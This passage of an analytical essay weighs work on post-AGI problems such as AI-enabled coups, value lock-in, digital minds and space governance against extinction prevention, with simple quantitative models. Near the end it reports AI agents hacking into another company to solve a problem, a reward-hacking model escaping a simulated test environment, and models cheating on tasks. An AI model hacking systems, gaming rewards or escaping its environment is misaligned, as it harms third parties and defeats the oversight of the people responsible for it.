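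More computing power may also bring smaller and smaller gains. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as extra chips, grows about tenfold a year. If each new step in ability needed ten times as much as the last, AI would improve at a steady pace. They cannot rule out that progress will keep accelerating, but they think current methods may reach their limits by the end of the decade. They suggest that AGI might bring a series of large changes instead of a single one. In that case, a society that got one decision badly wrong might still have a say in the next.

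### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The window would probably be shortest if AI research began to feed on itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a paper from September, try to measure how close this is. They call an acceleration *self-sustaining* if AI progress keeps speeding up without any growth in outside inputs, such as human researchers and computing power. In simplified form, it depends on three things:

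strength of the feedback loop = (better algorithms per unit of research) × (research gained from more capable AI) × (capability gained from better algorithms)

A better algorithm needs less computing power to train a model of a given ability. If the product is above 1, each improvement makes the next ones come faster. If it is below 1, progress slows unless people keep adding researchers or chips.

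Cunningham and colleagues measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many tests. They calculate that the loop becomes self-sustaining if one extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate from reports of how much AI speeds up engineers that the gain per point has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, and they think it is rising.

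The ratio of 9% to 15% is 0.6. As a rough illustration of the difference, if each gain led to another 0.6 times as large, an initial gain of 1 would add up to 1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + … = 2.5, with the gains shrinking toward zero. If each gain led to another 1.1 times as large, the total would grow without limit.

The gap between 9% and 15% is not very reassuring. Engineers may misjudge how much AI helps them. Estimates of how fast algorithms improve, counting every stage of building a model, range from 3.5-fold to 10-fold a year. AI companies have published nothing on how much they spend running AI for their own research. An error in any of these could change either percentage a lot.

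AI can improve quickly even when the loop is weak. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the leading companies' staff grew two- to threefold a year and that the supply of AI chips grows more than threefold a year. Revenue from AI also pays for more chips. When they add this to their model, self-sustaining acceleration becomes easier to reach.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models AI improvements much as epidemiologists model infections, based on how many further improvements each one causes. In this model, AI progress can become self-amplifying before anyone sees it accelerate, and it can also be rapid without being self-amplifying. A government that waits for visible acceleration to prepare may therefore start too late.

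In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse thought there was a roughly even chance that AI-driven software research would accelerate itself. The 9% estimate is consistent with this because it describes AI that mostly assists human researchers, whereas they were asking what would happen once AI could replace them.

Even a strong feedback loop could soon run into a bottleneck. Suppose a training method has two processes that each cost 50 units. If AI cuts the cost of one to a thousandth, the total falls from 100 to 50.05, and almost any further saving has to come from the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt.

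They also warn that an acceleration could be narrow. AI may improve very quickly at work that is easy to check, such as code and parts of mathematics, but much more slowly at running a hospital. The 2026 achievements that Genewein and colleagues list fit this pattern. AI systems translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, and found nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system. These are weak evidence that AI could soon govern a country. But an AI that is good at finding security flaws could do a lot of damage well before it can do most people's jobs.

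In a later interview, *Ajeya Cotra on whether it’s crazy that every AI company’s safety plan*, Cotra expects AI to automate AI research in the early 2030s and rapid change to follow. People who expect slower change point out that over the last century new technologies have sustained economic growth without accelerating it. Others reply that growth of 2% a year is itself recent, since the economy grew by only about 0.1% a year around 3000 BC. For a long time larger populations produced more ideas, which supported larger populations, and AI that builds more AI could restart this loop. Faster change would require AI that can do physical work as well as research.

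### Slow adoption may not lengthen the window

Firms often take decades to make good use of a new technology. Power stations opened in the 1880s, but electric motors supplied only about half of the power in American factories by around 1920, partly because owners had to redesign the buildings. In the 2021 question session, the writer Gwern similarly argued that firms had done so little with machine learning because automating one task gains little while people still do the surrounding work by hand. Gwern also pointed to remote work, which many firms had thought impossible until a pandemic forced them to try it. Cotra agreed that this explained a lot, but inferred that many uses of machine learning could not have been hugely profitable, or more people would have built them.

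AGI might spread faster than electric motors did, because it could do much of the reorganising itself. A firm might hire AGI the way it now hires a remote worker. It would also get cheaper. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the cost of a given AI task could fall at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. Even if AI is cheap, Cunningham and colleagues point out, people may keep research jobs that it could do, because of regulation or delay.

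The window could be short even if adoption is slow, because AI research could accelerate inside a few companies while everyone else is still deciding whether to buy their products.

| | AGI spreads quickly | AGI spreads slowly |
|---|---|---|
| AI research accelerates | AGI is common for a few years at most before superintelligence | Superintelligence may arrive before AGI is common |
| AI research does not accelerate | AGI is common for a long time | AGI becomes common late, then stays common for a long time |

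If superintelligence arrives before AGI is common, there may be no window. A government that planned to write its laws after voters had seen AGI at work would have waited too long. Slow adoption would still help in one way, because a plotter could not seize an automated army before one was built.

The evidence does not settle whether the window is closer to two years or twenty. In the earlier example, someone who thought the two lengths equally likely would have a good reason to start now, because she would gain about 9.4 units on average from starting early, compared with 5.3 if she were sure the window was long.

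### Could later AI do the work better?

MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves raise the objection that there is little point in starting work early if a later AI could do it in an afternoon. On this view, a misaligned superintelligence will take over and make the other problems irrelevant, while people can ask an aligned one to solve them. They accept the objection for some kinds of work. A chemist who looks for new drugs by hand today may achieve little if AI will soon find them much faster. Most preparation for nanotechnology can also wait, because they expect the technology to come late.

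Extinction prevention faces the same objection. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that the public safety plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all involve using AI more as it improves. She thinks a crucial step is to work out when people can rely on what AI produces. Checking everything slows the work down, but people who stop checking may give AI the power to take over. A minister who asked an AI to design a constitution would face the same choice.

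The objection amounts to a discount on early work:

value of early work = (its value if nobody else would do it) × (chance that later AI would not do it in time)

If later AI has a 90% chance of doing the job equally well in time, early work keeps only 10% of its value. That may still leave it more valuable than safety research. Suppose an hour of post-AGI work would otherwise do 20 times as much good as an hour of safety research. After the discount, it would still do twice as much, or four times as much if later AI would also have done half of the safety research. But if post-AGI work started with only a fivefold advantage, the same two discounts would make the two kinds of work equally valuable.

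The discount should vary across post-AGI work. A detailed plan for dividing up distant galaxies could probably wait for better advisers, so a 90% discount might be too low. An agreement that has to be in force before those advisers exist should get a much smaller discount.

### Work that later AI might do too late

Some dangers may arrive before the AI that could deal with them. Plotters might seize a country using AI that is well short of superintelligence. They would then control the superintelligence that came later, so nobody else could use it to restore democracy. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to come before AI takeover, because AI systems could seize power more easily with help from people who already have some. Their reasoning is persuasive for a coup carried out through government offices and computer networks. A coup that needs robot soldiers may come later because robots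 are clumsy. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare their general dexterity in 2025 to that of an extremely drunk person. The argument does not apply to settling other star systems, which nobody is likely to reach before superintelligence. For that, they suggest an agreement that nobody sends settlers' probes out of the solar system until people have had a chance to think.

Early rules can also set precedents. States are now forming norms on autonomous weapons, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests these could affect how large a drone army each country builds later. The historical record is mixed. In 1899 several states agreed to a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons, and within twenty years some of them were bombing cities from the air. The 1925 ban on chemical weapons held up better. The armies fighting in Europe in the Second World War hardly used poison gas on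 the battlefield, though fear of retaliation probably mattered at least as much as the treaty. A rule made now may therefore last while rivals can punish violators, but they may be unable to punish the only state with superintelligence.

Some work takes years however good the advice is. A superintelligence could draft a treaty in seconds, but governments would still have to trust one another enough to sign it. American presidential elections are also fixed at four-year intervals, so if the window lasted two years, voters might choose the president for the whole window before it opened. A twenty-year window would include five presidential elections. If the window is short, delays like these are probably the best reason to start early. They matter most to altruists who can influence elections, senior appointments or the choice of company directors.

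Other opportunities exist only while nobody knows who will win. MacAskill and Moorhouse think virtually all Americans might agree today that no small group should be able to take complete control of the government. Once particular people saw that they might gain such power, they would resist any limit on it. States, too, are more likely to promise to share the benefits of AGI before they know who will win, but that opportunity may already be shrinking. A country that thinks it is far ahead has less reason to sign, and one that is far behind has little to offer in return. The winner might also break its promise. MacAskill and Moorhouse hope that AI could help make such promises credible, but at least part of the solution would then have to wait until AI is capable enough to help.

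Early work can also make later AI more useful. If officials have collected the right data, written clear questions and obtained permission to use the best systems, AI might start helping them three months sooner, which is an eighth of a two-year window. This kind of work should be discounted only slightly, because it adds to what later AI will do instead of duplicating it. However, bringing forward helpful superintelligence could bring forward a takeover. MacAskill and Moorhouse want people to have it earlier only if this does not increase other catastrophic risks, and nobody can be confident of meeting that condition before alignment is solved. The condition is easier to meet with narrower tools, such as a system that forecasts the effects of a proposed law.

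## Can work done now change a post-AGI society for good?

A law that altruists get passed while they still can may lapse a few decades later. In May 2026 Hutchinson gave this as her main reason for doubting that concentrated power is comparable to extinction. Extinction is clearly permanent, whereas most other effects of what people do "wash out", often within years and especially over centuries. The outcome of Roman politicians' fights over the price of grain mattered a great deal to hungry citizens, but nobody can say whether it left anyone alive today better or worse off.

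*Here Are The Pathways*, by the founder of Formation Research, counts a feature of the world as locked in if it stays stable for centuries or longer. Longtermists need changes that last much longer, because if civilisation could last a billion years, a law that does good for a thousand years improves only a millionth of that time.

### What would make an institution last?

MacAskill replies in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that although history has been in constant flux, technology could remove the causes. Past rulers died, and they could not choose what the next generation would believe or build institutions that would reliably follow their wishes after their deaths. Inventions, floods and foreign rivals also upset their plans. MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably for a while but always comes to rest.

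His main example of a lasting institution comes from *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. Suppose a world government wants to keep its constitution for ever. It could:

1. train an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as a goal
2. give that AGI authority over military and police machines, which would also stop anyone from building disloyal ones
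3. store copies of the AGI in many places
4. reload the original from time to time, to check that the working versions have kept their goals as they learned

MacAskill compares reloading the original AI to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to explain what they meant by the US Constitution. Two rival countries could enforce a treaty the same way if each could verify that the other's machines would uphold it.

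Copying is probably the easy part. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of damage in any year, independently of the others, and engineers repair damaged copies by comparing them with the rest. With three copies, a majority would be damaged in the same year about once every 3,400 years. With five, that would happen about once every 100,000 years. A saboteur could damage all the copies at once, but a government that controlled every army would face few saboteurs.

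Training an AGI that reliably wants to enforce the constitution is much harder, so this kind of lock-in depends on progress in alignment. The original AGI might also have to rule on kinds of mind that nobody had imagined when the government trained it. It would have to guess what its makers would have wanted, and a bad guess could stand for a very long time.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman call a feature of society locked in once people can rule out most of the ways it might have turned out in the long run. A locked-in society can still change. If either the United States or China came to dominate the world, for example, its government might change a great deal afterwards, but which country won could still affect how the world turned out in the long run.

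Forethought's essay describes several ways people could also preserve their values. If Stalin had been able to upload his mind in the 1950s, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. A later dictator might not need police, because he could design citizens who sincerely approved of him. Even without a dictator, parents and companies might give new minds the moral opinions of the day, which would end the slow progress that comes from each generation seeing things differently. A religious zealot might alter his own brain so that no evidence could weaken his faith.

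Space settlement could make an early distribution of power permanent if defenders have the advantage, as MacAskill expects. Even an auction of star systems would favour whoever was richest at the time. In a comment on Hutchinson's post, OscarD suggested that the first expansion to other galaxies would probably be a lock-in of this kind. Hutchinson replied that later, faster probes might overtake the early ones, though she thought very rapid technological progress could make a difference.

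The distance matters a lot here:

longest delay a faster probe can make up = (distance ÷ slower speed) − (distance ÷ faster speed)

Suppose the early probes travel at 99% of the speed of light and the later ones at 99.9%. On a trip of ten light years, a later probe can overtake an early one only if it leaves less than 33 days after it. On a trip to the Andromeda galaxy, roughly 2.5 million light years away, it can leave almost 23,000 years later and still catch up. The first groups to launch could therefore secure nearby stars, but they could lose distant galaxies, which contain nearly all the resources, to anyone who later built slightly faster probes. That race would end only when nobody could improve the probes further.

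### New technology may sweep the old rules away

Hutchinson accepts that immortal rulers would make lock-in more likely. But new technology has shifted the balance of power many times and undone earlier achievements, and AI would bring new technology unusually fast. A constitution written in 2027 would have to survive the resulting upheavals before anyone could build an AGI to protect it.

Suppose this takes ten years. If each year brings a 10% chance that events overturn the constitution, it has a 35% chance of lasting until the AGI is ready. If the yearly chance is 30%, its chance of lasting falls to 3%. A longtermist might accept those odds, since 3% of a billion years is 30 million years. But the constitution could also survive and do harm in a world its drafters did not foresee.

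MacAskill replies that rulers may not need the final technology at the start. Suppose a world government can make itself safe for ten years, uses those years to secure the next twenty, and uses those to secure the next forty. He calls this *lock-in escape velocity*. If the government had a 10% chance of losing power in each period, it would have a 35% chance of surviving the first ten periods, which total more than 10,000 years. If the chance of losing power also halved each time, the government would have about an 81% chance of ruling forever.

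These odds are so good because the model assumes that rulers become more secure the longer they rule. Real regimes often have not. The Soviet government had crushed nearly all opposition by 1950, but it was gone by the end of 1991. MacAskill would answer that Soviet leaders aged, died and made mistakes that superintelligent advisers might have prevented.

Escape velocity is also much more useful to a government than to an altruist with a policy proposal. It shows how powerful people might preserve their rules, but an outsider still has to influence which rules they preserve. MacAskill thinks the framers of the United States Constitution may already have done this. If their country wins the race to superintelligence and builds liberal ideas into institutions that AI enforces, their work might last indefinitely.

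In March 2025, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen asked MacAskill whether the case for improving the future depends on expecting lock-in soon, in an EA Forum discussion titled *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025). MacAskill answered that lock-in this century is quite a bit more likely than extinction. He also said that most of the long-term impact of today's choices would come through a "billiards dynamic", in which a choice made now affects a later event that becomes permanent. Mogensen's gut reaction was that extinction is at least as likely as lock-in, though he had not thought about it much.

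An attempt to change a post-AGI society permanently can fail at any of several steps. Say an altruist has a 5% chance of changing the rules on asteroid mining, those rules have a 20% chance of shaping the rules for other stars, and the later rules have a 30% chance of becoming permanent. She then has a 0.3% chance of a permanent effect, which may be worth a lot if she has correctly judged which rules are better.

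Even MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes differ, to fall by only about a third by 2100. He attributes most of that reduction to events other than human extinction or an AI takeover.

### Is survival any more permanent?

Ben Millwood, another commenter on Hutchinson's post, questioned whether extinction prevention lasts. If the risk stays high, an altruist who prevents extinction this century has only delayed it. With a constant risk:

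average further survival, in centuries = 1 ÷ (risk of extinction per century)

If the risk of extinction is 10% per century, humanity survives for another 1,000 years on average. If the risk soon falls to 0.001% per century and stays there, the average rises to ten million years. Mogensen made the same point in the symposium, where he used the term "time of perils" hypothesis for the belief that risk is high now but will later become very low.

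People who hold this belief often expect space settlement to lower the risk, because no single disaster could then reach everyone. Millwood replied that space settlement might also preserve ideas and social structures. He granted that someone could still reasonably think survival is special.

His argument is weaker for an institution that has to work everywhere. If people live around a thousand stars, humanity is very safe from extinction, because one surviving settlement can repopulate the rest. But if all thousand settlements began with the same law against mistreating digital minds, and each had a 10% chance per century of abandoning it for good, only about five would still have it after 5,000 years.

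However, spreading out may not be enough to make people safe. If one settlement could build a weapon that destroyed all the others, survival might depend on a shared authority that prevented this forever. Millwood's reply would then be right, because people could not have permanent safety without a permanent institution, and its other rules might last as long as its ban on the weapon.

Forethought's essay also raises doubt about whether extinction is a special case. As MacAskill and Trammell argued, another species or aliens might replace humanity. If each had an independent 50% chance of doing so, this part of the universe would stay empty only a quarter of the time if humans died out. If the replacements used it as well as humans would have, preventing human extinction would be worth 75% less than it first appears.

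The essay also argues that Hutchinson's objection counts against much AI safety work. After a takeover, AI systems would probably build a civilisation of their own. Someone who wants to prevent that for the sake of the distant future has to believe that the AI civilisation would be worse than a human one. If she can judge this, it is hard to see why she could never judge which of two human governments would lead to a better future. She might reply that the difference between humans and an unconscious AI is much larger and easier to foresee than the difference between two governments. That would justify more confidence about takeover than about most political reforms, but extinction would no longer be the only lasting effect we could predict.

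### A permanent reform may only have come sooner

Even a reform that lasts for ever may owe little to the people who campaigned for it. Vasco Grilo, also replying to Hutchinson, asked readers to suppose that the European Union's ban on battery cages for hens would never be repealed. He still thought that if campaigners had spent $10,000 less, the expected number of hens in cages a million years from now would be the same. Other people would eventually have ended the practice. He estimated that the ban brought the change forward by something like three to ten years:

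benefit of a donation = (increase in the chance of a ban) × (years by which a ban speeds up the change) × (hens affected each year)

In an invented example, a $10,000 donation raises the chance of a cage ban by 0.01 percentage points, and the ban would help 100 million hens five years sooner. The donation would spare hens an expected 50,000 years in cages. That is a lot of good for the money, but the benefit ends after five years.

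Grilo's objection applies equally to extinction prevention, and he raised it in reply to Hutchinson's claim that preventing extinction affects the future indefinitely. If other researchers would have found the same safety method three years later, finding it first prevented extinction only if the disaster would otherwise have happened during those three years.

Achieving a reform sooner can make a permanent difference if lock-in would otherwise have come first. Suppose a campaign wins legal protection for digital minds in 2031 instead of 2036. If lock-in comes in 2040, the campaign has added five years of protection. If it comes in 2033, digital minds stay protected from then on, whereas without the campaign they would have stayed unprotected. Someone who thinks lock-in is equally likely in each of the next fifty years should put a 10% chance on it coming between 2031 and 2036. If the protection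 would then last a million years, the campaign gains 100,000 years of protection in expectation.

Grilo is right that a reform's permanence alone proves little, and an altruist should ask whether the reform would have happened anyway before lock-in. His example of hens is a poor candidate for a lasting difference, because cheap egg substitutes might soon make cages irrelevant. Rights for digital minds are a better candidate, since people who profit from those minds' work may keep resisting such rights. But if lock-in never comes, or comes gradually enough for latecomers to catch up, most reforms will only have made changes happen sooner.

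### Can anyone foresee which effects will be good?

A lasting effect is worth aiming for only if people can tell in advance that it will be good. Manheim (2025), in *but is increasing the value of futures tractable?*, doubted that they can. He argued that societies and morals change in ways too complex to steer over centuries, and that there is very little evidence about what works, other than avoiding extinction. He also thought most interventions would do good in some plausible futures and harm in others, in proportions nobody can estimate.

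For example, altruists might persuade governments to adopt a rule that military AI must refuse to use force against citizens. The rule could stop a president from staging a coup, but it could also stop an elected government from defending itself against one. If the rule does one unit of good in 55% of futures and one unit of harm in 45%, its expected value is 0.1. If the percentages are reversed, it is −0.1. Someone who can't tell which case is true has no reason to support the rule, however long it would last.

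Nick Laing agreed with Manheim but pointed out that people have often improved the future by changing laws and customs in their own time. His examples included the abolition of slavery, votes for women and the ban on poison gas. Such reforms are good evidence that people can choose the right direction over decades, and sometimes over a century or two, but much weaker evidence about the next million years. That may not trouble everyone. Manheim noted in another exchange that some people care about the next two or three centuries but not much about what follows.

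Two other commenters expected AI to make it easier to steer the future. Derek Shiller thought technology would help people design institutions that perpetuate themselves. Tyler John argued that if people built powerful AI agents with stable goals that they understood, they could predict what those agents would do with the future. Manheim replied that this was an argument for investing in alignment, which most people would consider much closer to preventing existential risk. His reply is reasonable but incomplete, because someone would still have to choose the agents' goals.

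Altruists could reduce the risk of pushing society in the wrong direction by trying to keep options open. MacAskill's recommendations include "explicitly temporary commitments". For example, states might agree on asteroid-mining rules that expire after twenty years, so that a mistake would not last. But the owners of the first mines could become rich enough in those twenty years to block any change.

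### How hard is the work?

MacAskill sees tractability as the weakest part of his case and gives several reasons for pessimism. Some of the work, such as securing rights for AI systems, goes against the interests of people alive now. One organisation can also do less alone. A foundation can stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic, and a company can pay for alignment research, but rules for space or for AI rights need governments to agree, often internationally. Some work may come too early to be relevant, and some may take too long, as AI safety took many years to become a field. MacAskill therefore thinks this work is more promising if AGI is at least three years away.

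His reasons for optimism begin with the assumption that returns are logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of resources solves the same share of a problem. Small differences in that share then have enormous consequences:

| Share of the problem solved by each doubling | Resources needed to solve 10%, compared with now |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.07 times |
| 10% | 2 times |
| 1% | about 1,000 times |
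| 0.1% | about 10³⁰ times |

MacAskill infers that when people can make any progress on two problems, one is usually no more than about 100 times as tractable as the other. He estimates that work on Flourishing is 10 to 100 times less tractable than work on Surviving. If doubling the effort on Surviving solves 10% of that problem, doubling the effort on Flourishing would solve 0.1% to 1% of it. A thousandfold increase in effort on Flourishing, or about ten doublings, would solve 1% to 10%.

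Solving even 1% of the problem could be valuable. If S is 0.8 and F is 0.1, doing so would add 0.0072 to the expected value of the future, more than a third of the 0.02 that making survival certain would add.

MacAskill thinks work on Flourishing is less tractable than work on Surviving but more neglected, and that these differences roughly cancel out. Since he also thinks about 100 times as much is at stake in Flourishing, his figures imply that a newcomer would do about 100 times as much good there. He claims only that the two kinds of work are roughly comparable in value, because tractability is the figure he trusts least. For them to be equal, Flourishing would have to be 1,000 to 10,000 times less tractable than Surviving. Showing that the work is slow and difficult would hardly justify so large a gap, but Manheim doubts that people can reliably move the future in a good direction at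 all.

MacAskill also argues that expected tractability can't be very low where hardly anyone has tried. If post-AGI work has a 10% chance of being as tractable as AI safety and a 90% chance of being hopeless, its expected tractability is a tenth that of AI safety. This is a good reason to pay a few people to find out how tractable it is. But if there were also a 10% chance that the work would do as much harm as it would do good in the best case, the expected benefit would be zero.

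Opposition to a sensible proposal may be weak for now, because few people are paying attention and hardly anyone has a financial interest in who owns other galaxies. In the symposium that Tremlett organised, Tyler John described attempts to change the long-term future, a little cynically, as power grabs by people with particular values. He thought they would meet less competition if they left power where it is today and moved it only later. But because so few people are interested, it is also hard to get a busy minister to spend time on such a proposal.

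MacAskill is most persuaded by the history of AI safety. He was once very sceptical that anyone could do much about AI takeover, when the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute were almost the only places to work or donate, but now there are dozens. He recommends starting with what he calls "baby" versions of the later problems, such as deciding who may mine asteroids or what values today's AI systems should have. The history of AI safety shows that a small group can build a field, but it is weaker evidence that the field has made the world safer. Growth in the number of post-AGI researchers would leave the same doubt about whether their work was helping.

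### Is there time to solve these problems?

One objection to working on post-AGI problems now is that later AI could solve them. Dickens argues that if it can't, for instance because values lock in first, there is little hope of solving them in time anyway, since he sees no path to solving several of them before transformative AI arrives. He leans towards slowing AI down, which would give people longer to work on all of them.

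Dickens says work done now could still matter if AI arrives late enough for the work to succeed but too soon for people to put it off. He thinks this is unlikely because it is so specific, though he has not considered it much. It may be more likely than he suggests. He gives transformative AI a 25–75% chance of arriving within five years, which leaves a 25–75% chance that people have longer. He also asks whether people can solve each problem, but a partial result might be enough to matter. A rule that makes coups harder could be worth having even if it does not make them impossible. Dickens says he is quite uncertain about setting these problems aside.

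More time might not help if nobody used it well. *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* points out that most people don't care about topics such as AI welfare, so an aligned superintelligence might do better than humans would during a pause. It also considers a plan to build human-level AI, use it to work on these problems, and delay superintelligence until people have firmer philosophical foundations. The human-level AI would have to be aligned well enough to trust, and people would need to work out beforehand what governance would stop companies from going on to build superintelligence.

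### What would count as success by 2031?

Nobody can observe a million-year effect in five years. But altruists could look for results that would probably not have happened without them, that outsiders can check, and that a government or company could not quietly reverse. MacAskill's proposals cover autocracy, AI rights and space, and Dickens adds animals. For each of these, one could set a target such as the following:

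| Problem | A result that would count by 2031 |
|---|---|
| AI-enabled coups | A major military must, by law, let outside inspectors test whether its AI systems refuse illegal orders |
| Digital minds | Several leading developers adopt minimum standards of treatment, and an independent body checks them |
| Space | The main space powers sign rules on asteroid mining that they have to renegotiate after a fixed period |
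| Animals | Most leading developers train their models to consider animal welfare, and publish test results |

AI developers have taken some first steps. People at AI companies told Dickens that one leading developer already uses an animal-welfare test, and that it isn't very hard to get companies to pay attention to the subject. In August 2025 Anthropic gave two of its models the ability to end persistently abusive conversations. Under the constitution it published in January 2026, its models should refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic.

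These measures fall well short of the targets in the table. Each came from a single company, which can withdraw it, and employees might have introduced it without outside help. But they show that some of this work can produce a usable rule within a few years, at least where one company can act alone. Meeting the targets for armies and space requires governments to agree, which MacAskill expects to be the most difficult part.

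## How much can one more person reduce the risk of extinction?

Doubts about steering a post-AGI society favour extinction prevention only if a newcomer could do more good by trying to prevent extinction. An altruist may believe that AI has a 20% chance of killing everyone and still expect that spending her career on the problem would only lower that chance to 19.999%. She might expect so little because the field is already crowded, because the outcome is nearly settled, or because few of the disasters she could help prevent would kill everyone.

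### Returns shrink as the field grows

Hutchinson gives the growth of alignment research as one reason to think that more of it may help less than it used to. With the logarithmic returns that MacAskill assumes, every doubling of the field cuts the risk by the same amount:

total cut in risk = *k* × ln(people in the field)

cut from one more person ≈ *k* ÷ (people in the field)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and *k* measures how tractable the problem is. If each doubling cuts the risk of extinction by one percentage point, *k* is 0.01 ÷ ln 2, or about 0.0144.

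| People in the field | Cut in risk from one more person |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 6,900 |
| 400 | 1 in 28,000 |
| 1,100 | 1 in 76,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 690,000 |

About 400 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2022, and 1,100 in 2025. On this model, someone who joined in 2025 reduced the risk about 36% as much as an equally able person who joined in 2022, whatever the value of *k*.

The model leaves out the ways the field's growth helps. In the early years, a newcomer had few colleagues to learn from and no AI systems to study that resembled the dangerous ones, so the returns to adding people may have risen before they began to fall. Some parts of the field also still have plenty of work to do. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) list about 400 open research questions for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and others, and expect to make progress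 on only a small subset themselves.

A newcomer who worries about crowding could also move to a neglected problem that still threatens extinction. Under Hutchinson's post, Tobias Häberli announced a biodefence fellowship at Pivotal, which he described as more focused on avoiding extinction than most AI safety projects. Another commenter thought people doing biosecurity work around effective altruism tend to lose sight of how bad the worst pandemics could be. If only 100 people worked on those pandemics, and *k* were the same as for AI, one more person would reduce the risk of extinction 11 times as much there as in AI safety. But engineered pandemics may be much less likely than AI takeover to kill everyone. If each doubling of the workforce cut the risk by only a tenth of a percentage point, the newcomer would do just 10% more good in biodefence than in AI safety.

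### Is the outcome nearly settled?

Logarithmic returns assume that extra work always helps a little, but a safety method may fail completely until it is nearly finished. An S-shaped curve fits this better:

chance of survival = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−*x*))

The number *x* measures how far safety work has got compared with how far it needs to get. A small step forward raises the chance of survival in proportion to this:

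gain per unit of *x* = (chance of survival) × (1 − chance of survival)

| Chance of survival | Gain per unit of *x* |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0099 |
| 10% | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.09 |
| 99% | 0.0099 |

Extra work does about 25 times as much good when the chance of survival is 50% as when it is 1% or 99%. Similarly, another evening of revision helps a student on the border between passing and failing far more than one who is sure to pass or sure to fail.

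Two people who both put the risk at 50% could therefore disagree about how much a newcomer would achieve. One might think the contest is close, while the other might think that alignment is either easy, with a 99% chance of survival, or nearly impossible, with a 1% chance, and have no idea which. For the second person, the gain is only 0.0099 in either case, because the difficulty of alignment has already largely settled the outcome.

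However, even a small chance that the contest is close can justify the work. With a 10% chance of even odds and a 90% chance of being at one end or the other:

expected gain = (0.1 × 0.25) + (0.9 × 0.0099) ≈ 0.034

Nearly three quarters of this comes from the case where the odds are even. A newcomer who is unsure how hard alignment is should mostly choose projects that would help if it is moderately hard.

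Hutchinson gives some evidence that alignment has proved easier than people feared. Ten years ago, AI researchers could reasonably worry that AI would not understand human goals at all. Current models can usually work out what someone wants from a short, vague request. When their goals differ from people's, the difference is often easy to understand, as when a model cheats to finish a task. Language models learn from human writing, so they pick up many human concepts.

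This is good evidence that advanced AI will know what people want, but much weaker evidence that it will do what they want. In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI hacked into another company to solve a problem, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* describes a controlled experiment at Anthropic in which a model that had learned to exploit flaws in its reward system broke out of a simulated test environment. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September that researchers had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and were not clearly on track to find one. He also said the risk from today's models is low.

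These failures make it hard to believe that alignment is 99% solved. But they don't show that it is hopeless, since the agents at OpenAI were at least pursuing a goal that people could recognise.

Barnett and Scher are much more pessimistic. They expect loss of control to be the default outcome if anyone builds superintelligence soon, and they think it would probably end in human extinction. They say AI developers hardly understand how their systems work and have no robust way to steer them, and that learning enough to proceed safely might take decades. If they are right, another alignment researcher would start near the bottom of the curve, where one person's work hardly changes the risk.

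They do not conclude that newcomers should give up. They want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development anywhere, and then to halt it until researchers can justify going on. A halt could move the world a long way up the curve by giving researchers more time. Suppose the chance of survival is 1% and a long halt would raise it to 21%. A researcher who moved *x* by 0.001 would raise the chance of survival by about 1 in 100,000. An advocate could do as much by raising the chance of a halt by about 1 in 20,000.

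Whether an advocate could do that depends on how much support a halt can win. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. But researchers cannot impose a halt, and many who would accept a slowdown might oppose a halt. Barnett and Scher themselves describe a halt as difficult to implement, and rate the remaining danger of a bad lock-in as medium.

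### The answer depends on what dies out

Estimates of the risk of extinction range from under 1% to about 90%, largely because people count different things. The 2025 figures below come from the symposium Tremlett organised, and the 2026 figure comes from MacAskill's comment on Hutchinson's post. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the survey answers, which the research group AI Impacts collected in December 2024 and published in September 2026.

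| What the estimate counts | Whose estimate | By when | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event that stops life from Earth from ever spreading to the stars | MacAskill, 2026 | 2100 | under 1% |
| A point of no return towards the extinction of all intelligent life from Earth | MacAskill, 2025 | this century | 1–5% |
| A misaligned superintelligence wipes out the biosphere | Greg Colbourn, 2025 | this century, without a global moratorium | about 90% |
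| AI kills all humans | Hubinger, 2026 | within ten years | over 10% |
| AI causes human extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | AI researchers (median), 2024 | no date | 10% |

MacAskill's figures are low because he expects AI to spread through space after almost any takeover. Colbourn, who campaigns for a moratorium on superintelligence, thinks AI systems would probably not count as life or matter morally. If he counted them as intelligent life, his figure for total extinction would fall almost to zero, even though he would expect the same events. Tremlett took a middle position, telling the participants that a world full of AI systems without consciousness should count as extinction. Applying his definition therefore requires judging whether AI systems are conscious, which nobody can yet do with confidence.

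Under MacAskill's definition, a person can do very little good by preventing extinction, however skilled she is at it. Suppose the chance of total extinction is 1%, and F, the expected value of the future given that people or their successors survive, is 0.1. Removing the whole risk would do only as much good as raising F from 0.1 to about 0.101.

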